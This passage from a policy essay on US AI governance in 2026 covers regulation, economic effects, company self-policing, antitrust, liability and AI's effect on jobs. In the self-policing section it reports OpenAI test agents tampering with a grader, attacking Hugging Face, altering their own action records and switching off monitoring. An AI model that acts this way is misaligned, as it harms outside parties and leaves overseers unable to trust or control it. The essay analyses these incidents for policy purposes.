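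Flexible duties also have problems. A duty to take "reasonable steps" is vague, so a careful company might do too much and a careless one too little until a court settled what it required. The regulator would also need experts who understand new models, and CAISI has struggled even to keep a director. A regulator that stretched an old duty to cover a new danger might lose in court, because in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress could avoid part of this problem by explicitly giving the agency power to set and revise technical standards.

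Waiting for a better understanding of AI is also risky. The UN panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. It reported that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. If Congress waits two years, it could have to write its first rules during an emergency.

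Kupor's own idea of dividing AI regulation among existing agencies also relies on old law, because most of those agencies' main statutes are decades older than today's models. If those statutes are still useful, Congress can write broad duties that last. So the risk that rules will become outdated is a good reason to avoid fixed technical requirements, but it doesn't justify having no duties at all.

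### Do rules protect large firms from small ones?

In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", or trying to get the government to write rules that served the company's interests. The argument is that regulation burdens small companies more than large ones because many compliance costs are about the same for every company. Hiring ten lawyers is a minor expense for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars but could bankrupt a start-up. Large firms can also lobby for rules that match what they already do. They might therefore welcome regulation as a cheap way to keep competitors out.

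Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence for this. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in 2023 that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% shortly after the law took effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which increased the market share of Google and Facebook.

But the GDPR also covers small firms, while the Obernolte–Trahan draft and the state frontier laws exempt firms with revenue below $500 million from the main duties. Leaders of large companies also do not always welcome oversight: Musk and Zuckerberg lobbied against the draft order in May.

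The revenue threshold can also exempt too much. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of an earlier model. That revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but at the same pace it would still be below $500 million in 2027. Zhipu's stock market value was about $65 billion in July 2026. An American start-up could likewise have billions of dollars from investors, a dangerous model and almost no sales.

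Congress could apply the rules based on a different criterion, such as what a model can do. That would cover a small developer with a dangerous model, but it would also impose costs on the kind of company Sacks wants to protect. Government-funded testing for small developers would reduce those costs.

Sacks could fairly reply that thresholds don't remove every indirect cost. Larger companies may pass their duties on to suppliers through contracts, and a later Congress could lower the threshold. Government reviews also risk favouritism, as Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledged.

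However, large firms can benefit from informal arrangements at least as much as from binding rules, since they had an early say in both the unpublished review framework and the accord. A public law would let small companies read the rules and object to them. The biggest obstacle for a new developer is the cost of computing power, which the frontier bills would barely change.

### Would rules cost the country growth?

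Trump praised the executives who signed the accord for a technology he said would bring "unbelievable growth". The economic argument against binding rules is that AI investment is propping up the American economy, that regulation would scare investors away, and that the lost jobs and income would outweigh any harm the rules prevented.

Two figures seem to support the first step. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported Furman's calculation that the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of 2025 if investment in data centres and information technology is excluded. In February 2026 the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributed a third of American growth to AI spending and to spending by consumers whose technology shares had risen, according to Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the ‘wealth effect’ from tech stocks*.

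#### Investment

The 2025 figure removes one category of spending and leaves everything else unchanged. It doesn't measure how the economy would have grown without the AI boom, because companies might have built other things and interest rates might have been lower. In November 2026 Furman addressed that question with the Federal Reserve's large economic model, which estimates how households, companies and the central bank respond to one another.

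By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their computing and communications equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of this extra investment was imported. Imports don't add to American GDP, so only the remaining quarter, roughly 0.3% of GDP, counts directly. The total effect in the model, including other effects, is also about 0.3%, or some $100 billion a year. The stock market boom also raises GDP, because richer shareholders spend more. Together, the extra investment and the boom raise GDP by about 0.6% and lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

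Part of the AI investment boom has displaced other investment. With the economy already near full employment, extra demand tends to push up interest rates, which makes it more expensive to build a house or a factory. Private investment outside data centres and computing and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction spending, adjusted for costs, fell 22% in a year, though AI was probably not the only reason.

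In the worst case, the buildout would end and the AI stock gains would disappear. The model predicts that growth would then be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, without a recession. Furman stresses that this is only one model, and a crash could do more damage than it predicts. Still, a rule requiring audits and incident reports is very unlikely to end the whole boom. Share prices can also fall without new rules. On 23 July 2026, the seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion in value as investors worried about how much the companies were spending, according to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*.

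#### Productivity

The better economic case for AI is that it could help people produce more per hour. Furman's estimates of 0.3% and 0.6% don't include this effect. He sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". In July he told Feng that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that the data showed no "AI miracle". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also found small effects so far and traced the recent rise in productivity to causes that probably predate generative AI.

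Investors are betting on much more. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, a figure discussed in Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). Productivity may need to nearly triple to justify the spending, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026), which features the economist Jessica Wachter.

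Weak early figures don't rule out a large gain later. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) defends the boom partly by recalling that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. Furman is also optimistic, and expects annual productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5%. Over ten years, that difference would make output per hour about 10% higher than it would otherwise be, many times the gain he attributes to the buildout and the stock market.

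A rule that prevented such a gain would be very expensive. But Furman thinks most firms have not yet adopted AI on a large scale, perhaps 10% have learned to use it well, and companies use only a small part of what existing models can do. If he is right, growth over the next few years depends mainly on how quickly other businesses learn to use those models. Strict rules on using AI in hospitals or banks could slow that growth, but safety tests for the developers of the next frontier model would affect it much less.

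## Have the companies policed themselves?

The companies have partly policed themselves. In 2026 the leading companies disclosed failures that no federal law required them to disclose, held back some models and let outsiders examine their systems. They also repeatedly lost control of their AI agents, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from the companies or from evaluators who worked on the companies' terms.

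### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some tasks were impossible because of faults in the test. Agents stuck on those tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and within five days about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

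The agents were trying to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated grader would also check how they got them. Hundreds of agents therefore joined projects to fool or tamper with the grader, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI does not seem to have built a check on how the agents got their answers.

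The direct damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that Hugging Face found the intruders had reached five customer datasets. The agents' behaviour is more worrying. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway. Some also altered the records of their own actions, which companies rely on to supervise them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

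OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. In August it acknowledged that agents had also compromised part of its own research infrastructure. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's failures included the visa applications that a test model filed on a live State Department website and the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

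These disclosures may have been far from complete. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to his investigators but had told the public about only 27. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an incident.

### Warnings from staff

On 29 September, the day of the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu noted. If the report is accurate, it is the most damaging evidence against self-regulation, because the staff responsible for finding the problem did so and the company still didn't fix it in time. The accord's board committees are meant to prevent this, but they can do so only if warnings reach them.

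Some employees gave up on internal channels. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. David Robinson had left OpenAI by early October, calling its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Two resignations are weak evidence of what most employees think, but Robinson's is more informative than most because he had led the writing of the safety reports that outsiders use to judge OpenAI's models.

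By November the doubts had spread further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The article was not a survey, so "many" could mean a small minority. Saying a model is too powerful to sell can also make a company look good when it is about to offer shares. But employees who own shares have a financial reason to want the company's best product released, so their doubts are harder to dismiss.

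### Halted releases and outside access

The companies sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to Rugaber and colleagues. Altman said the next day that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Anthropic's six-week delay followed in November. Both companies were competing for customers and investors at the time, so these decisions probably put them at some disadvantage.

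Halting a release does not reduce the risk from a model that the company keeps using internally, like the unreleased one involved in the July attack. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is an inadequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous earlier. Anthropic also said, in response to the Axios story, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It plans to limit employees' use of the delayed model, which at least addresses the risk from internal use.

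Outside evaluators also got more access than in earlier years. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the risks from agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but Musk's company did not. METR also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. In the spring, its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents. In the autumn, they spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

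Despite its access, METR (2026) publicly rejected part of Anthropic's February risk report, which assessed the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR's May review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how people used the model. Its sample was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. Anthropic invited METR back twice more that year, which a company that only wanted praise would probably not have done.

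### What the evaluators could not check

The companies still set the terms. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and the company chose which dates they could examine. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR said the company had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted.

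METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. The larger pressure came from not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. METR acknowledged in a footnote that this concern had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, and any evaluator that can work only by invitation will have the same problem.

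After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, decides what to examine and can subpoena the airline's records. A full investigation of an AI incident would need similar freedom. Under METR's own proposal, which The Decoder described after the July attack, investigators would trace the behaviour back to the training that may have caused it and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. That could take weeks or months.

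#### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed the limits even more clearly. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for oversight because if each model helps build the next one faster, outsiders have less time to examine each one.

From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the estimate as uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most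 of the increase.

Readers cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently, and no other team can examine it.

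Anthropic said it removed the information because it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious safety reason not to publish it, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a public body that could read it in private. On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee in London wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, thinks Congress should subpoena the material. A congressional committee can read documents in private, though it would need staff who could interpret them.

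Anthropic also told METR more than it told the public. In its August risk report, the company described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

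The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It is unclear whether the review prompted the announcement. Anthropic set the threshold, decided when it had met it and controls most of the evidence.

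### Why a company might not slow down alone

On 12 September, during METR's assessment, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts this appeal with METR's finding that his own company had roughly doubled its pace. The contrast doesn't necessarily mean that Amodei was insincere. METR's data ended less than seven weeks after the essay, too soon to tell whether Anthropic had changed course.

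Suppose two companies, A and B, must each choose between racing and slowing down. The table shows A's score and then B's for each outcome, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together (3 points each) than race (1 point each). But a company that slows down alone gets 0, because it loses its customers and the other company builds the risky model anyway.

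A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, then slowing down is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if *p* is greater than one half. Two companies that both want to slow down may still race because each doubts the other. In this version reliable information would solve the problem, so an evaluator that could confirm each company's pace to the other would be useful even if it found nothing wrong.

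The problem is harder if the prize for getting ahead is larger. If the score for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from slowing down. Each company will then race even if it is certain that the other will slow down, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Information and promises no longer help, but a penalty of more than 1 for racing would, because slowing down would then be the better choice whatever the other company did.

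Nobody can measure the real scores. A company's situation is closer to the second version if it expects the first developer of superintelligence to gain a permanent advantage, or if its investors will leave when it falls behind. In both versions, adding companies makes cooperation harder. If five rivals each had an 80% chance of slowing down and decided independently, all five would slow down only about a third of the time.

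David Sacks's advice that worried laboratories should slow down on their own makes sense if they would lose little by slowing alone, but Amodei evidently thinks they would lose a lot. In a second essay, at the start of December, he proposed five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a law would bind Anthropic and at least its American competitors.

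### Can competitors agree to slow down?

Without such a law, the companies could try to agree among themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products could be one. Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

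Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold talks on safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both may be right, because they may be describing different kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, or warn one another about a new kind of failure, without much legal risk. An agreement not to start a larger training run before March would be legally riskier, and the two-company example suggests that a slowdown needs this kind of agreement.

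On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. On the facts known so far, the case looks weak. Executives can say in public that an industry should slow down without agreeing with each other to do it, and since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, similar behaviour by competitors has not been enough on its own to support such a claim. The plaintiffs would also have to explain METR's finding that one of the alleged conspirators had sped up. Even if the suit fails, it may make company lawyers more reluctant to let executives discuss the pace of development with rivals.

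The lawsuit also shows why an informal waiver might give companies little protection. Even if the Justice Department says it has no plans to challenge an arrangement, customers can still sue. Protection from private suits generally has to come from Congress. There is good reason to keep any exemption narrow, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could use the same meetings to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

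A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid most of this antitrust risk, because the companies would not need to agree on limits among themselves. The administration has so far offered neither such a law nor the waiver. It relies on companies to restrain themselves, but they could be sued if they coordinate to do so.

### What liability adds

Courts can also make carelessness more expensive. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported. A coalition of state attorneys general that included Pennsylvania's had already demanded more openness from the company. Bonta makes two main claims:

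- OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices, which would violate California's Unfair Competition Law.
- Its way of developing models endangers the public so widely that it is a "public nuisance", a legal category that covers harm to rights the whole community shares.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the company's published technical reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. His first point could hurt OpenAI in court, because if every laboratory knew that agents might escape their limits, OpenAI would have a harder time arguing that it could not have foreseen it.

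Bonta's office announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th, and filed its complaint seven weeks later. The complaint includes the figure of more than 80 incidents, which voluntary disclosure had not produced. Unlike METR, an attorney general can demand documents that a company doesn't want to share and can set the scope of an inquiry without the company's agreement.

The fines may matter less. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for a company seeking investment at a reported value of $1.4 trillion. But a court could count differently, as in 2022, when a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting each of its misleading marketing materials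 for a medical implant separately. Bonta is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for an order to change how OpenAI develops its models. Such an order would be binding, unlike anything in the accord.

He may not get it. California courts have accepted the nuisance theory against makers of lead paint, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected it in a 2021 opioid case, and no court has settled how it applies to an AI model in testing. A judge would also have to decide what safeguards are adequate without a federal standard. The suit also came four months after the attack. Liability can deter another company from taking the same risk only if that company thinks the harm is likely enough, and traceable enough, for someone to sue. It is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or leave the courts unable to function.

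The suit also shows why lawyers may advise companies against candid incident reports. Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own publications, including its October report that agents had disabled monitoring and a later research paper which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Super Intelligence Force's proposal to go easier on companies that report incidents in good faith would partly address this problem. Courts and prosecutors could go further by treating concealment as the more serious offence, so that OpenAI would face greater legal risk from the incidents it left out than from the 27 it disclosed.

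## What is the government doing about jobs?

The administration has concentrated on training people and collecting data because it expects AI to help most workers, not replace them. It has published little about what these measures cost or achieve. No law makes developers pay when their products take over people's jobs. Total employment has not collapsed, but young people are finding it harder to get the kinds of jobs that AI can do, and economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

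### The official view

The July 2025 action plan promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work", not replacing it. Six months later, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers defended this view more fully in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The council accepted that the evidence was mixed. One study had found falling employment among young programmers and customer service workers, while others had found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment.

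But they thought history favoured workers, partly because people often use more of a resource once they learn to use it more efficiently. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect, now called Jevons' paradox, in 1865, after more efficient engines had increased the demand for coal.

The Council set three conditions for the same thing to happen with labour. AI must make workers much more productive, the savings must lead to lower prices, and sales must grow enough to outweigh the fall in labour needed for each one. Suppose ten lawyers draft 100 contracts a month and AI doubles what each can draft. Five lawyers could now do the old work. If lower prices bring in orders for 300 contracts, the firm needs 15 lawyers. If orders rise only to 150, it needs seven or eight. If the firm doesn't cut its prices, orders may not rise at all, and five lawyers will be enough.

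The Council cited radiologists as an encouraging case, because their employment is now at a historic high despite past predictions that AI would replace them. It also said that AI could break this pattern if it became able to work as independently as people do, or if it raised productivity without creating new demand for labour.

The second half of that warning is ordinary economics, but the first half describes what the leading companies are trying to build. The Council noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim for superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual tasks people can, but it mostly left such systems out of its analysis. Its optimism about the AI of January 2026 therefore doesn't extend to the AI that the administration is helping these companies develop.

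Officials have mostly kept to the optimistic view. In February, Pierre Yared, the Council's acting chair, dismissed a scenario of mass job losses that had shaken the stock market, according to PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears*. Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, expects "more augmentation in jobs" and new kinds of work. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, conceded a little more in November 2025, though he did not predict large job losses. He told CNBC that AI was making workers so productive that firms might not need to hire new graduates, and that the labor market could go through a "quiet time".

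### Training workers

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI education. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* describes a task force, chaired by Kratsios, that would run a Presidential AI Challenge for students and teachers and find private partners to provide AI lessons in schools. The Education Department was to favour AI when awarding teacher-training grants. For adults, the Labor Department was to expand AI-related apprenticeships and encourage states to spend federal training grants on AI skills. The announcement gives no budget and no target for how many people should complete a course.

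The training grants come from the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which gives states roughly $3 billion a year for all kinds of training and job-search help. Encouraging states to spend this money on AI skills redirects existing funding but doesn't increase it. Nine days after signing the order, the administration proposed merging these grants with other programmes and cutting the total by about $1.6 billion.

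According to the Department of Labor, the action plan made AI skills a core aim of federal education and workforce funding. It also told the department to use discretionary money to quickly retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, and asked the Treasury to clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free. The department has apparently not published how many workers it has retrained this way. In February 2026 it released an AI Literacy Framework, a guide for people who design courses. GovCIO's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* describes the framework as part of an effort to promote industry-led standards.

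Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that Sonderling counted 530,000 active registered apprentices in August 2026, about half of Trump's goal. The total includes apprentices in trades such as electrical work and plumbing. It doesn't show how many apprentices are learning to use AI, or how many came from jobs that AI had taken over.

A review in CSET's *Promises and Progress* welcomed the new momentum but found that training systems were fragmented and public funding was too low. It also warned that moving programmes out of the Education Department could mean losing the expertise needed to run them.

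The largest new sum on public record is private money. RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped found, started in June with more than $500 million for education and training. Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that the nonprofit planned to work mainly with states and large employers, not the federal government.

### Collecting the data

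"The government does not have the data," Sonderling told Axios. As a remedy, the action plan called for a research hub in the Labor Department that would regularly analyse AI's effects on work and plan for different scenarios. The hub took about a year to appear. In April 2026 an official was still promising it in "the coming months", according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). By July the Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* had a public page that listed 41 founding partners but no findings or budget.

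The partners have promised to share data and insights with the department. They include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Walmart, along with recruitment firms and job sites. No labour union is on the list. Neither is Anthropic or ADP, the payroll company whose records underlie the best-known study of AI and young workers.

The companies know things that no federal survey can capture, such as which tasks people give to a chatbot. But relying on them for data is the same kind of deference that the administration shows them on safety. The partners take part voluntarily, and a company that sells AI to employers has little reason to share figures showing that its customers then hired fewer people. Sonderling has promised to publish the findings, which would at least let outsiders look for gaps.

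The government's job statistics have become weaker at a bad time. Fewer employers and households answer the surveys that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses to produce the monthly jobs figures. In August 2025 Trump fired the agency's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data. Sonderling blames the agency's loss of credibility on an earlier revision that lowered its estimates of job growth under Biden. The Senate confirmed a longtime BLS economist, Brett Matsumoto, as commissioner in August 2026. According to FedScoop, the agency plans to start surveying the public's adoption of AI in January 2027, more than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

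Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, is the most natural member of the Super Intelligence Force to handle jobs. He told Curi that the administration has to take people's "anxieties and the concerns seriously". He planned to start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. The force will presumably not publish any findings on employment until its report in February.

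### What the Stanford study found

The evidence at the centre of the debate comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which Stanford University economists first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses ADP's payroll records to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The economists sort occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far a language model could take over a job's tasks. They then compare how employment in each group has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

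Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation on data up to July 2025 gave 15%. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Young workers may be more affected because AI is better at written knowledge, which is what new graduates bring, than at what people learn on the job.

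#### Why total employment can still rise

The same study found no sign of job losses across the whole economy. An imaginary workforce of 1,000 shows how both findings can be true. The percentages for young workers and for the total come from the study. The group sizes are invented, and the growth rate for older workers is calculated from the other figures.

| Group | Jobs in November 2022 | Change | Jobs in June 2026 |
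|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 60 | −11% | 53 |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 40 | +10% | 44 |
| Everyone older | 900 | +7% | 963 |
| Total | 1,000 | +6% | 1,060 |

If the first group had grown by 10% like the second, it would have 66 jobs, 13 more than it has now. Total employment has still risen by 60 because the first group, which shrank, was small to begin with.

A gap like this can appear when nobody loses work. Suppose that four of the 60 young people in exposed jobs move to less exposed jobs and nothing else changes. The two groups then have 56 and 44 jobs. Employment in the less exposed jobs has grown 10%. The same growth in the exposed jobs would have brought them to 66, so 56 looks 15% too low, yet all 100 people are still working. The 19% is therefore not an unemployment rate or a count of lost jobs. Total employment can also grow while people who spent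 four years preparing for the jobs that shrank face real hardship.

#### Objections to the study

The main dispute is about the cause. Companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap, and interest rates then rose sharply. Software firms, which employ many young people in jobs exposed to AI, might have cut back on hiring even if ChatGPT had never existed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report several weaknesses in their study. Some of the gap between more and less exposed occupations emerged before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and their sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole economy.

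But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the three economists leave out technology firms and computer jobs. High interest rates also don't explain why the declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks. The economists call their results early indicators, not proof that AI is responsible.

Other researchers are more doubtful. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a Brookings review of recent work, judged the evidence inconclusive and called claims of harm to particular groups premature. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no "discernible disruption" to the wider labour market since ChatGPT's release, the Daily Herald reported.

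Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect from AI on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with CEO Dario Amodei's warnings of a white-collar "bloodbath". The two men may disagree less than the headline suggests, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei was forecasting the next few years.

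### Other evidence from 2026

A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US estimated that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the Stanford study, the main cause was less hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) notes the researchers' caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. The estimate also rests on the untestable assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace.

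Federal figures by occupation are more precise, but they don't show causes either. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports that the number of customer service representatives fell by about 130,180, or 4.8%, in a year. AI may have caused that decline, as the headline implies, but the article also lists a 21% fall since 2022 in the number of broadcast announcers and radio DJs, whose audiences were moving to streaming services well before chatbots arrived.

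Employers attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to AI from January to November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The 2026 cuts attributed to AI made up 21% of all announced cuts, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). In November, the companies citing AI included insurers and consumer goods makers as well as technology firms.

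These figures could be too high or too low. Some chief executives may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, while others may avoid mentioning it to prevent bad publicity. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts attributed to AI are less than 1% of the year's layoffs and dismissals.

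The latest monthly figures are poor but hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The two numbers come from separate surveys, and unemployment can fall because people stop looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics will revise the jobs figure, and one month of data could not show an effect of AI.

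It is fairly safe to conclude that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind, since payroll records, job advertisements and many graduates' experiences all point the same way. It is much less certain that AI is the main reason. Beech (2026) explains in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that federal data cannot settle the question. Employer surveys often record only whether a firm uses AI, and the government doesn't link the answers to what happens to that firm's workers.

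### Should the government wait?

One argument for waiting is that if officials don't know which workers AI will harm, they may protect the wrong ones. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. A government that had followed this advice would now have a shortage of radiologists. Limits on automation could also keep services from becoming cheaper for everyone, and those lower prices are how Jevons' paradox is supposed to create jobs.

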